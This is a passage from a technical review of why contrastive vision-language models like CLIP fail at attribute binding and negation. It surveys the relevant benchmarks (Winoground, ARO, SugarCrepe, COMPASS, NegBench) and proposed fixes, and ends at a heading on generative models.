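Complete captions would end the information imbalance, but the model might still fail to learn binding, or tying a property to the right object. "Red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" contain the same words, so a model that scores a caption by its words and ignores their order cannot tell them apart. This is called bag-of-words behaviour. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue that contrastive training rarely penalises it.

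A batch of four pairs is enough to see why. Imagine a model that represents each image and each caption as an unordered set of four words, leaving out "and". The cosine similarity of two sets is the number of words they share, divided by four. For the image of a red cube and a blue sphere, with *t* at CLIP's starting value of about 14, the results are:

| Caption in the batch | Words that match the image | Similarity | Probability |
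|---|---|---|---|
| red cube and blue sphere | 4 | 1 | 99.8% |
| green cube and yellow sphere | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| red cone and blue cylinder | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| brown dog and white sofa | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

The loss is about 0.002 for this image and no higher for the other three, so learning which colour goes with which shape would barely lower it.

If a captioned picture of a blue cube and a red sphere replaces the dog and sofa, each of the two red-and-blue images has a similarity of 1 with both of their captions. The model then divides the probability for each image almost equally between the two captions, and raising *t* doesn't help. The loss for each image is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and the model can reduce it only by representing which colour belongs to which shape.

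Web collections contain few pairs of examples that differ only in arrangement, because their developers aimed for variety. Even if every CLIP batch of 32,768 contained one such pair, ignoring the arrangement would add only about 0.00004 to the average loss. Number and position likewise matter only when another caption in the batch fits the image in every other respect.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that CLIP did poorly on ARO, their benchmark of swapped captions, because it could learn to match captions to images without using word order. To support this, they shuffled the words in every caption of two standard test sets and checked whether four models could still match captions to images. In other runs, they cut each image into strips or squares and shuffled those. Most models did almost as well as before. The team also cited an earlier experiment in which replacing training captions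 with unordered words did little harm to zero-shot classification. The shuffling tests show that a model can match captions and images well without using order, but they don't establish that this is why CLIP failed to learn it. Testing that requires training models on different data.

### Experiments that change the captions

In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) trained small CLIP models from scratch on synthetic data. Each image shows one or two handwritten digits in a three-by-three grid, and each digit has six attributes: colour, size, rotation, thickness, swelling and fracture. A program writes the captions. In the binding test, the model chooses between the right caption and one that swaps an attribute between the two digits, so chance accuracy is 50%. The researchers counted only images for which the model had recognised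 the attribute on both digits, so that recognition failures would not affect the score.

They varied four properties of the data: how many images show two objects, how many captions name both, how many attributes captions give per object, and how often one object is salient, meaning it stands out. In the synthetic images, a salient digit is in the central cell, and the caption always describes it first.

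To find realistic values, they examined 100 image-caption pairs from CC12M. About 95% of the images contained several objects, and about 90% had a salient object. Captions named around 60% of the objects and gave only 0.57 attributes per object on average. In the best settings they found, every image had two objects, neither of them salient, and every caption named both, with an average of 3.5 attributes each. The table shows binding accuracy (%) with these ideal settings and after changing one or all of them to the realistic values.

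| Training data | Colour | Average of all six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| Ideal, but only 95% of images have two objects | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Ideal, but only 60% of captions name both objects | 95.9 | 83.9 |
| Ideal, but 0.57 attributes per object | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Ideal, but 90% of images have a salient object | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| All four realistic | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Leaving an entire object out of 40% of the captions did no harm, but leaving out attributes brought binding close to chance. This is probably because a swapped colour can matter in training only when the caption gives the colours of both digits. If the program picks attributes at random, less than 1% of captions with 0.57 attributes per object give both colours, compared with about 34% of captions with 3.5 attributes per object.

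Gurung and colleagues single out salience as a likely key factor, although sparse attributes did at least as much damage in these runs. When only salience changed, the captions still named both digits and gave as many attributes on average as in the ideal run. Unlike with sparse attributes, then, a loss of detail can't have caused the drop. The researchers suggest that the model can identify the right caption mostly from the central digit's attributes, without working out which attributes belong to the other digit.

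Binding improved as captions gave more attributes, but declined again above 3.5 per object. With that many, almost every caption in a batch has a different set of attribute words, and the set alone identifies it. Colour supports this explanation, since it was easy to recognise but bound poorly in many runs. There are seven colours and only two or three values of every other attribute, so knowing which colours are present rules out most of the wrong captions.

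Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about real captions in *No Hard Negatives Required*. A model rarely needs to bind attributes to objects to match a long description to its image, but it may need to for a short phrase such as "a red couch", because many other images contain a couch and something red. Longer captions can therefore reduce the information imbalance and still leave a model with bag-of-words behaviour.

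### Whether the data or the objective is to blame

A shortage of competing captions does not seem to be the only problem, because larger batches, which contain more near misses by chance, did not solve it. Gurung and colleagues increased the batch from 16 to 256 pairs and also enlarged the embeddings. On realistic data, this raised average binding accuracy from 52% to 59%. Rotation reached 74%, but four of the six attributes stayed at 55% or below. On ideal data, the same larger model scored at least 98% on every attribute. Hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images that differ only slightly from the right ones, raised colour accuracy on realistic data from 50% to as much as 77%, compared with 95% on ideal data without them.

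Neither the contrastive loss nor the dual encoder therefore prevents a model from learning binding. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) reached the same conclusion with other synthetic scenes in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*. When the training data covered enough of the possible combinations of properties, their dual encoders learned to bind properties in combinations missing from training. With less coverage, the models still recognised the separate properties of a new object but failed to identify which ones belonged together.

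Other researchers attribute the weakness more to the architecture. Pham and colleagues argue that each encoder completely loses the links between nouns and adjectives when it compresses its input into a single vector. That claim is too strong for CLIP, because linear probes that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on its image embeddings identified the attributes of particular objects with about 90% accuracy in scenes with two objects and around 60% in crowded ones. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) gives a geometric proof that swapped captions become indistinguishable, but its assumptions can't all hold for the dual encoders that did learn binding.

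Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame the objective and the data together, which fits these results best. Binding helps reduce the loss only when captions in the same batch differ in which attributes belong to which objects, and ordinary captions seldom do. Changing the data was enough to teach binding to small models when the only objects were ten digits, with 504 combinations of attributes. Photographs contain far more kinds of object, and Gurung and colleagues considered it too expensive to label enough of them to repeat the experiment. They also tested only binding, so the best settings for teaching number, position or absence could be different.

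## Testing whether a model knows which property belongs to which object

Gurung and colleagues could test binding cleanly because a program wrote all the captions for their synthetic digits. Binding is harder to test with photographs. If a tester swaps the nouns in "the horse is eating the grass", anyone can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture, and a model might too. A binding test therefore has to show that the model picks the right caption and that it needed the image to do so.

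### Winoground: two images and two captions

A model cannot pass *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) by looking at the captions alone. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption matches only one of the photographs, so a model that prefers the same caption for both gets one photograph wrong.

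Call the images *I*₀ and *I*₁, their captions *C*₀ and *C*₁, and the model's similarity score *s*. An example counts towards the text score if the model picks the right caption for both images:

$$
s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)
$$

It counts towards the image score if the model picks the right image for both captions:

$$
s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_0,I_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_0)
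$$

It counts towards the group score only if all four comparisons come out right. Here is an example with made-up similarities:

| | Photo of plants around a bulb | Photo of a bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In each column, the right caption scores higher (0.31 to 0.30, and 0.27 to 0.26), so the example passes the text test. In the rows, the first caption scores higher with the right photo, but the second scores higher with the wrong one (0.30 to 0.27). The example therefore fails the image test and the group test, although three of the four comparisons are right. The model gives the first photo a higher score with either caption, and this difference outweighs the small effect of word order.

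If the four similarities were random numbers, a model would have a 1/4 chance of passing the text score, because it depends on two comparisons that share no numbers and the model has a 1/2 chance of getting each one right. The same holds for the image score. For the group score, both right pairings must score higher than both wrong ones. Four numbers can fall in 24 orders, and the right pairings take the top two places in 2 × 2 = 4 of them, so the chance is 1/6.

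Crowd workers reached 89.5% on the text score, 88.5% on the image score and 85.5% on the group score. CLIP scored 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. Guessing on 400 examples would usually give a text score between 21% and 29%, so CLIP was slightly above chance on that score. None of the 12 kinds of model that Thrush and colleagues tested reached chance on the image or group score. Scores that far below chance suggest a fixed preference for one image, as in the example above. When both photographs came from the same series and looked very similar, CLIP's image score was zero.

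These results are from 2022, and some of the failures are not failures of binding. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), an earlier analysis found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Some captions are also ambiguous. For example, all ten crowd workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" as a match for both photographs in its example, one of which shows a child looking at someone *through* the glass.

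High scores can also be misleading. CLIP's text score was 81% on 26 examples where reordering the caption changes the meanings of individual words, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", but 35% on examples that swapped objects and 23%, about chance, on those that swapped relations. The test set has only 400 examples, so removing the unsuitable ones leaves few to test with.

### ARO: many examples, but one image each

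Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted enough examples to measure properties and relations separately. They built ARO mostly from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs annotated with objects, their properties and the relations between them. They picked pairs of objects, each at least a quarter of the image's width and height, cropped the image around the pair, and filled in a caption template.

In each of the property test's 28,748 cases, the model chooses between two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The relation test has 23,937 cases, with pairs such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on both tests. In a third test, the model chooses between a caption from COCO or Flickr30K and four scrambled versions of it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

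CLIP scored 62% on properties and 59% on relations. It picked the unscrambled caption 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on Flickr30K, so it does react to word order. BLIP, which is also trained on captions, matched CLIP's 59% on relations but scored 88% on properties. FLAVA scored 24% on relations, far below chance.

CLIP's 59% on relations is an average that gives every relation equal weight, however rare. Almost two thirds of the cases concern "to the left of" or "to the right of", and CLIP scored 49% on each, so an average over all cases would be much closer to chance. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.8% on relations and 61.6% on properties for a larger CLIP model, so increasing the model's size did not solve the problem here.

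The earlier shuffling tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues also suggest that CLIP makes some use of word order. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of COCO's 5,000 test images, but for only 34.1% when the words in the captions were shuffled. BLIP's share fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers, but even with shuffled captions it scored far above the one in 5,000 expected from guessing.

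### Passing the test without the image

Unlike Winoground, ARO has only one image per example, so the swapped caption is always wrong. A model can therefore score well by choosing the more sensible sentence, without using the image.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two programs on ten tasks from existing benchmarks without giving them the image. One, called Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. Each picked the caption it rated higher. These programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks. They could do so because the benchmarks include wrong captions that are implausible or badly worded, such as "The grass is eating the horse" in ARO, "Ground in a basket on the flowers" in CREPE and "Sheep is hardwood" in VL-CheckList. Simple rules produced these captions by swapping or replacing words.

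#### How SugarCrepe repaired the captions

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, from COCO images and captions in three steps:

1. They had ChatGPT write the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them grammatical and sensible. From "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", it produced "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".
2. They checked each wrong caption against the image by hand, because some changes leave a caption true. If "child" becomes "girl", the new caption may still fit.
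3. They balanced what remained. For each example, they measured how much more plausible and more grammatical the right caption was than the wrong one. If 100 examples favoured the right caption by certain margins and only 40 favoured the wrong one by the same margins, they kept 40 of each.

The result has 7,512 examples, in which the wrong caption adds, replaces or swaps something. Hsieh and colleagues left out negation, because "no" or "not" would always have marked the wrong caption. Vera and the grammar checker now scored between 49% and 50%, while people scored at least 97% on every type of change.

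The 17 CLIP models did best when the wrong caption named a different object, and the strongest model reached 97% accuracy on that test. They did worst on swaps, which test binding most directly, scoring between 50% and 75% regardless of model size or training data.

The repaired test, SugarCrepe, also showed that a popular remedy, fine-tuning CLIP to reject altered captions, helps less than it had seemed to. After training on swaps generated by fixed rules, a model scored 94% on other swaps made by the same rules, compared with 69% after ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the scores were 76% and 71%. Most of the apparent improvement in matching properties to objects had come from learning to spot odd sentences.

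#### Why balancing was not enough

SugarCrepe's balancing removed the cues that Vera and one grammar checker could detect, but other models can detect others. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks and ran several text-only models on three of them, including SugarCrepe. The simplest was a language model, LLaMA 2, that picked whichever caption it gave the higher probability:

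$$
\log P(\text{caption})=\log P(w_1)+\log P(w_2\mid w_1)+\dots+\log P(w_n\mid w_1\dots w_{n-1})
$$

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the caption's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each term is negative, so longer captions tend to get lower totals, which is enough to spot most captions with something added. Dividing the total by the caption's length lowered accuracy on added objects from 92% to 16%.

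They also trained a model to caption images, trained it further on COCO captions, and then tested it without the images. They call this model a blind captioner. The table compares accuracy (%) on SugarCrepe, where chance is 50% throughout.

| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP, with the image | LLaMA 2, text only | Blind captioner, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an attribute | 68.2 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
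| Adds an object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Replaces an attribute | 80.0 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Replaces a relation | 69.2 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Replaces an object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Swaps attributes | 64.0 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Swaps objects | 61.4 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

The blind captioner beats CLIP on five of the seven types, including both kinds of swap. The extra training on COCO raised the captioner's average from 79.0% to 82.4%. People wrote the right captions for COCO and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a model trained on COCO captions can partly tell them apart by style.

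Udandarao and colleagues then tested whether better filtering could have prevented this. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used for balancing averaged 52.7% on the finished benchmark. Two closely related models averaged about 68%, and another language model, Flan-T5-XL, reached 79.5%. Filtering with one model removes only the differences that model detects.

None of this proves that CLIP itself uses these cues. CLIP's low scores on swaps are still good evidence of a weakness, since it failed even though cues that would have helped were available. High scores and improvements are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues, for example, raised CLIP's score on SugarCrepe by 1.81 points with a simple way of comparing words with parts of the image. But of the 2,754 examples with something added, only 35 have captions of equal length. When the researchers kept only pairs of equal length,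 the same method lowered the score by 0.73 points.

Researchers still use these benchmarks to measure progress. In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) raised CLIP's score on SugarCrepe's replaced relations from 68.8% to 77.1%, and on VL-CheckList's relations from 63.6% to 70.2%. Text-only models that Udandarao and colleagues tested scored higher, at 81.7% and 88.1%. The new model may well be better at relations, but we can't tell from these scores alone.

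### Separating binding from the difficulty of long captions

A model that can combine the things it recognises may also fail on a complicated caption because it didn't recognise one of the things named. CREPE showed that accuracy falls steadily as captions name more things, and researchers usually blamed the difficulty of combining them. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation with a benchmark called COMPASS.

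They had GPT-4o mini, a language model, turn the annotations of 5,000 Visual Genome images into captions with a known number of elements. An element is an object, an attribute or a relation. The caption "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room ..." has five elements: three objects (sofa, living room, ceiling), one attribute (dark brown) and one relation (in).

For a caption with *N* elements, they made *N* wrong versions, each with one element replaced. "Sofa" might become "chair", for instance. In the composed test, the model passes if the full caption scores higher than all *N* wrong versions. In the decomposed test, each element gets its own short caption, such as "There is a sofa in the image", which has to beat the same sentence with "chair". The model passes only if it gets all *N* short comparisons right. The integration gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

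$$
\Delta = P(\text{pass decomposed}) - P(\text{pass composed})
$$

A positive gap means the model does worse when everything is in one caption. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for four models. OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and PE-CLIP are contrastive models. Qwen3 is short for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a much larger embedding model released in 2026.

| Elements in the caption | OpenCLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-CLIP | Qwen3 |
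|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and attributes | 2.4 | 12.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 |
| Objects and relations | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| All three | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

Every gap is positive, but most are small compared with the overall decline. On captions with objects and attributes, OpenCLIP's composed pass rate fell from 55.7% with two elements to 7.5% with twelve. Its decomposed pass rate fell almost as far, from 55.3% to 9.6%. Each short caption contained only one element to check, so combining the elements can't explain that part of the decline.

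Much of the drop follows from the scoring rule, which requires the model to get every element right. A model that judged each element independently with 82% accuracy would pass all twelve only about 9% of the time. By the same calculation, a 55.3% pass rate with two elements implies about 74% accuracy on each. OpenCLIP therefore doesn't seem to judge single elements less accurately in longer captions, but it has more chances to make a mistake.

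Guessing also distorts the gap as a measure of how much accuracy a model loses when it has to combine elements. A model that picked at random among the full captions would pass the composed test with probability 1/(*N* + 1), while one that guessed on every short caption would pass the decomposed test with probability 1/2ᴺ. For five elements, these are 17% and 3%, so guessing would produce a gap of about −14 points. A model with a gap near zero may therefore still lose accuracy when it has to combine elements.

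#### Which elements make a caption harder

In a second experiment, Gandhi and colleagues kept the number of wrong captions at four and replaced elements of only one type at a time. They then estimated how accuracy changes with each additional object, attribute or relation in the caption:

$$
\text{accuracy}_t = \alpha+\beta_O n_O+\beta_A n_A+\beta_R n_R
$$

Here *t* is the type of element replaced, *n* is the number of elements of each type, and each *β* is the change in percentage points per additional element.

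Accuracy on each type of element (object, attribute or relation) fell mainly as the number of elements of that type rose. In captions with all three types, each additional attribute lowered the four models' accuracy on attributes by 2.9 to 4.1 points. Each additional object lowered accuracy on objects by 1.9 to 2.5 points, and each additional relation lowered accuracy on relations by 1.7 to 2.9. Adding elements of other types often raised accuracy slightly, so caption length can't fully explain the drop. One exception was Qwen3, whose accuracy on attributes fell by 3.7 points with each additional relation, more than with each additional attribute.

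Gandhi and colleagues suggest that models may have a limited capacity to track several elements of the same type. The test's design offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. All four wrong captions change the same attribute when the caption contains only one, but they usually change different attributes when it contains four, so the model has to know more of them to pass.

COMPASS also doesn't test binding in the strict sense, because the replacement words never come from the image's own annotations. If the wrong caption has a white sofa, the annotators recorded nothing white in the picture, so a model could reject the caption without knowing which object has which colour. The results support only the narrower conclusion that low accuracy on long captions is not, by itself, evidence of a binding failure.

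Gandhi and colleagues didn't run a text-only model on the task either. They used GPT-2, a small language model, to compare how predictable the right caption was with how predictable the closest wrong one was, and found negligible or small differences. This is reassuring, but it leaves out the other three wrong captions. A text-only model that could rule those out and then guessed between the remaining two would be right half the time, compared with one in five by chance.

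### A procedure for a sound binding test

A tester can avoid most of these problems with a few hundred well-chosen examples:

1. Find pairs of images that show the same objects and properties in different combinations, such as a red cup beside a blue plate and a blue cup beside a red plate. Write one caption for each image, using the same words in both. Take both images from the same source and have the same person or template produce both captions. Udandarao and colleagues found that when a benchmark mixes real images with generated ones, models can tell them apart by that difference alone.
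2. Ask several people to match the images and captions, and remove any pair on which they disagree. This catches ambiguous captions like the one about the magnifying glass.
3. Test whether the model recognises each object and each property separately, with captions such as "a red cup" and "a green cup". Report binding accuracy for the examples where it does, alongside the result for all of them.
4. Run text-only baselines. At a minimum, always pick the shorter caption, then use a language model's total probability and its probability per token. Add a model trained on captions from the same source if possible. With properly paired images, every such baseline scores exactly 50% on single choices between captions and 0 on the text score, so any other result reveals a mistake in the data. If there is only one image per example, print the best text-only score next to the model's, separately for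 each type of change.
5. Calculate the text, image and group scores, and compare them with 25%, 25% and 16.7%. On 400 examples, guessing will usually give a group score between 13% and 20%. Look at the single comparisons as well, because a model that always prefers one image can score far below chance while still responding slightly to word order.
6. For a model that someone has fine-tuned on altered captions, add hard positives, which are reworded captions that are still true. Otherwise, a model that has learned to reject any altered caption will look as if it understands the change.

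## Testing negation

To handle the query "a beach with no people", a model has to score images higher for showing a beach and lower for showing people. But in nearly all the captions the model learned from, the word "people" accompanied images that do show people, so a score based on matching words goes up when people are present.

Suppose beaches and people each have a direction in the embedding space, at right angles to each other. An image of an empty beach lies along the beach direction, and an image of a crowded beach lies halfway between the two directions. If the text encoder ignores "no", a query for a beach with no people also lies halfway between them. Its similarity is 1 to the crowded beach and 0.71 to the empty one, so the wrong image ranks first. If the query instead pointed along beach minus people, its similarity would be 0 to the crowded beach and 0.71 to the empty one, and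 the empty beach would rank first.

### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that measures how well models handle negation. It has 79,000 examples in 18 task variations, covering photographs, videos and medical images. For each image, the researchers listed the objects it contains, as well as objects that often appear with those but are absent. Where a dataset had no object labels, a language model proposed the absent objects, and an object detector checked that they were absent. The researchers then used templates to turn the lists into captions, which a language model reworded.

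In the retrieval task, the query is an ordinary caption plus a statement that an object is absent, such as "There is no x in the image". The score is recall@5, the share of queries for which the labelled image is among the model's top five. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the true caption for an image from four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. The options follow three patterns: affirmative ("This image includes A"), negation-only ("This image does not include B") and mixed ("This image includes A but not B").

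On COCO, adding the negated object lowered CLIP's recall@5 from 54.8% to 48.0%. The drops were larger on 10,000 pairs of generated images in which only one image of each pair contains a given object. NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned to reject swapped captions, lost 23 points, and CoN-CLIP, which its developers fine-tuned specifically on negation, lost 18.

On the multiple-choice task, most models scored close to 25%, and the best result was CLIP's 39% on COCO. Larger CLIP models and SigLIP did no better. Two medical models had to choose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and the same sentence with "not". Their accuracy was 15.8 and 33.2 points lower than when they chose between two diseases.

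#### Affirmation bias

On one set of photographs, VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negation-only. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias, a tendency to treat a negated statement as affirmative.

Affirmation bias explains why the second score is so far below chance. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives an example in which CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" for a photograph that shows one, when the right answer was "A car is not included in this image." A true negation-only caption names only things that are missing from the image, so a model that ignores negation gives it a low score. Almost any caption that names something visible, including a false denial, will score higher.

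To see how the text encoders represent negation, Alhamoud and colleagues put each object's name into 24 affirmative and 24 negated templates and compared the embeddings. In CLIP and NegCLIP, the affirmative and negated embeddings overlapped. CoN-CLIP separated them but gave nearly the same embedding to every negated caption, whatever the object. A text-only sentence encoder separated the captions by both object and negation.

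#### What the retrieval task measures

Many of COCO's images resemble one another, but only one counts as correct for each query. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that several photographs may fit "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight" equally well. They replaced the labels with a generative model, Qwen3-VL, which checked whether each retrieved image fit the rest of the query and whether it contained the negated object.

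With the largest version of Qwen3-VL as judge, CLIP's top image matched the rest of the query 47.2% of the time, and both matched it and lacked the unwanted object 40.3% of the time. So about 85% of the matching images lacked the unwanted object, compared with 86% to 88% for three fine-tuned models. NegCLIP had the best overall score, 53.1%, because it found matching images more often, not because it avoided the unwanted object better. A model can therefore do well on this task while largely ignoring the negation, so the multiple-choice task is a better test.

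### Fine-tuning on negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues then generated two sets of negated captions for about 10 million images from CC12M. The first has about 30 million captions that mention absent objects. The second has about 40 million captions arranged as multiple-choice questions, with one true caption and three hard negatives per image. The table gives results on COCO as percentages.

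| Model | Further training data | Recall@5, ordinary queries | Recall@5, negated queries | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP | Ordinary CC12M captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CLIP | Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP | Negated captions and questions | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP | None | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP | Negated captions and questions | 69.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

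The paper's abstract reports a 10% increase in recall and a 28% increase in multiple-choice accuracy, but its introduction gives 40% for accuracy. The results support 28. Both gains are in percentage points, but they come from different runs. NegCLIP gained 28 points in accuracy from the combined data, while CLIP gained 15. CLIP gained 10 points in recall from negated captions alone, and ordinary captions produced 6.5 of them.

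Training on negated captions reduced the difference between ordinary and negated queries to 0.7 points, compared with 4.3 after training on ordinary captions. It also raised multiple-choice accuracy, which training on ordinary captions lowered. Adding the multiple-choice questions to the training raised accuracy further but lowered CLIP's recall on ordinary queries by more than four points.

The averages also hide a remaining weakness. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) reports that when the right answer was negation-only, CLIP trained on the combined data scored 33.2% on COCO and NegCLIP scored 25.9%. NegCLIP was still at chance on the questions that test negation most directly, even after training on some 70 million captions.

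Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already does well. Sammani and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP, which was fine-tuned on template captions, retrieved unrelated images for negated queries. When Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues used CoN-CLIP as the text encoder of an image generator, the generator left out the unwanted object 68.3% of the time, compared with 28.5% with CLIP. But it drew the requested object only 27.7% of the time, compared with 97.3% with CLIP.

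Training on one use of negation does not necessarily help with another. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes captions that deny something in the image, which are false, from captions that deny something absent, which are true. Models fine-tuned for one kind did worse than the original CLIP on the other.

### Changing the scoring rule

Other methods leave CLIP as it is and change how it scores a negated caption. SpaceVLM splits "A but not N" into two affirmative captions with embeddings *e*_A and *e*_N. It treats everything within a certain angle of an embedding as that concept's region, and looks for the part of A's region that lies outside N's. It then compares images with the direction at the centre of that part:

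$$
d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_A-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_N
$$

Here *θ* is the angle between the two embeddings and *α* is the radius of each region, set by a similarity threshold *t* = cos *α*. (The paper's equation has a plus sign, but its pseudocode subtracts, as the geometry requires.) If *t* is 0.93 and the two captions have a similarity of 0.9, then *d* is about 1.30*e*_A − 0.35*e*_N. This lowers the query's similarity to N from 0.90 to 0.82. With the same threshold, the formula fails if the captions' similarity is below about 0.73, because it then adds some of N instead of subtracting it.

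SpaceVLM raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy on COCO from 39.2% to 66.3%, and from 6.6% to 71.8% when the answer was negation-only. The rule applies only to negated queries, so it doesn't affect ordinary ones. The method needs a language model to split each caption, and Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues fine-tuned one for this, so the method is "training-free" only in the sense that CLIP itself isn't trained. They also tuned the threshold for each dataset, although accuracy varied by only about three points between 0.90 and 0.95.

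Pokhrel and colleagues take advantage of the fact that CLIP is much better at affirmative captions. For "a kitchen with no toaster", their method, NAES, deletes the negated phrase, matches "a kitchen" to the image, and lowers the score if the image also matches "toaster". For a caption that consists only of a negation, nothing remains after the deletion. The method then reflects the evidence for the object around a reference value *c*:

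$$
\text{score}(\text{no toaster}) = 2c-\text{evidence}(\text{toaster})
$$

If *c* is 0.20, evidence of 0.26 for a toaster gives a score of 0.14, and evidence of 0.15 gives a score of 0.25. A second version of NAES also compares the objects named in the competing answers. The table shows accuracy (%) on COCO's multiple-choice questions by type of correct answer, for CLIP models of the same size. The figures for the other methods come from published results and were not rerun under identical conditions.

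| Method | Affirmative | Negation-only | Mixed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.0 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
| CoN-CLIP | 15.6 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| CLIP with NegBench's combined data | 73.1 | 33.2 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| SpaceVLM | 77.4 | 71.8 | 50.0 | 66.3 |
| NAES, each caption scored alone | 76.8 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| NAES, using the other answers | 76.6 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 78.7 |

The last row applies only when a user can supply a short list of competing captions. Accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points with six or eight options, though some of that drop may be because the questions were harder. NAES also took 4.6 times as long as CLIP on multiple choice and 1.7 times as long on retrieval.

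In retrieval, the right image came first for 33.3% of negated queries, up from 25.0%. Deleting the negated phrase added 4.5 points, averaging two wordings of the query added 2.3, and penalising images that contain the unwanted object added only 1.5. This is further evidence that a model's score on the retrieval task depends mainly on whether the extra noun distorts its ranking of the images.

NAES also depends on recognising objects. A weak match for "toaster" may mean that the toaster is small or partly hidden rather than absent. Finding a skier in the image doesn't show whether the caption "a skier not looking at the camera" is accurate.

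### Changing the training objective

Radiology reports often state that a disease is absent, so medical models should have less trouble with negation if the main cause is its rarity in training text. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bi-MCQ*, tested three models on chest X-rays with the prompts "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image for which the prompt is true scores higher than one for which it is false, with 0.5 being chance. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on the affirmative prompt but between 0.24 and 0.43 on the negated one, so X-rays that showed a disease tended to match "There is no [disease]" better than X-rays that didn't. However, at least one of the models had learned from reports reduced to structured facts, so the models may have seen less negated wording than radiologists write.

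Kim and Lee attribute the problem to the contrastive objective. "No pneumonia" is true of most X-rays, so matching it to one of them teaches a model little. Their method, Bi-MCQ, replaces the contrastive loss with two kinds of multiple-choice question. In one, the model picks the true statement about an X-ray from affirmative, negated and mixed options. In the other, it picks the X-ray that fits a statement. Bi-MCQ also replaces the similarity score with cross-attention, a layer that can weigh individual words and image patches.

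After this training, the three models scored between 0.82 and 0.84 on negated prompts, about as well as on affirmative ones. Contrastive fine-tuning on both kinds of prompt also helped one of the models, CARZero, but left a larger gap between its scores on the two kinds. When the researchers froze CARZero's encoders and trained only the layers on top, it still reached 0.78, up from 0.43 before training. Much of the necessary information was therefore already in the encoders' outputs.

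Bi-MCQ needs disease labels for training, and the improvement doesn't always carry over to other hospitals' images. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, CARZero reached 0.81 on negated prompts, but the other two models stayed at 0.49 and 0.45. On CheXpert, another collection, CARZero's affirmative score fell from 0.92 to 0.90.

### Generative models and NegVQA

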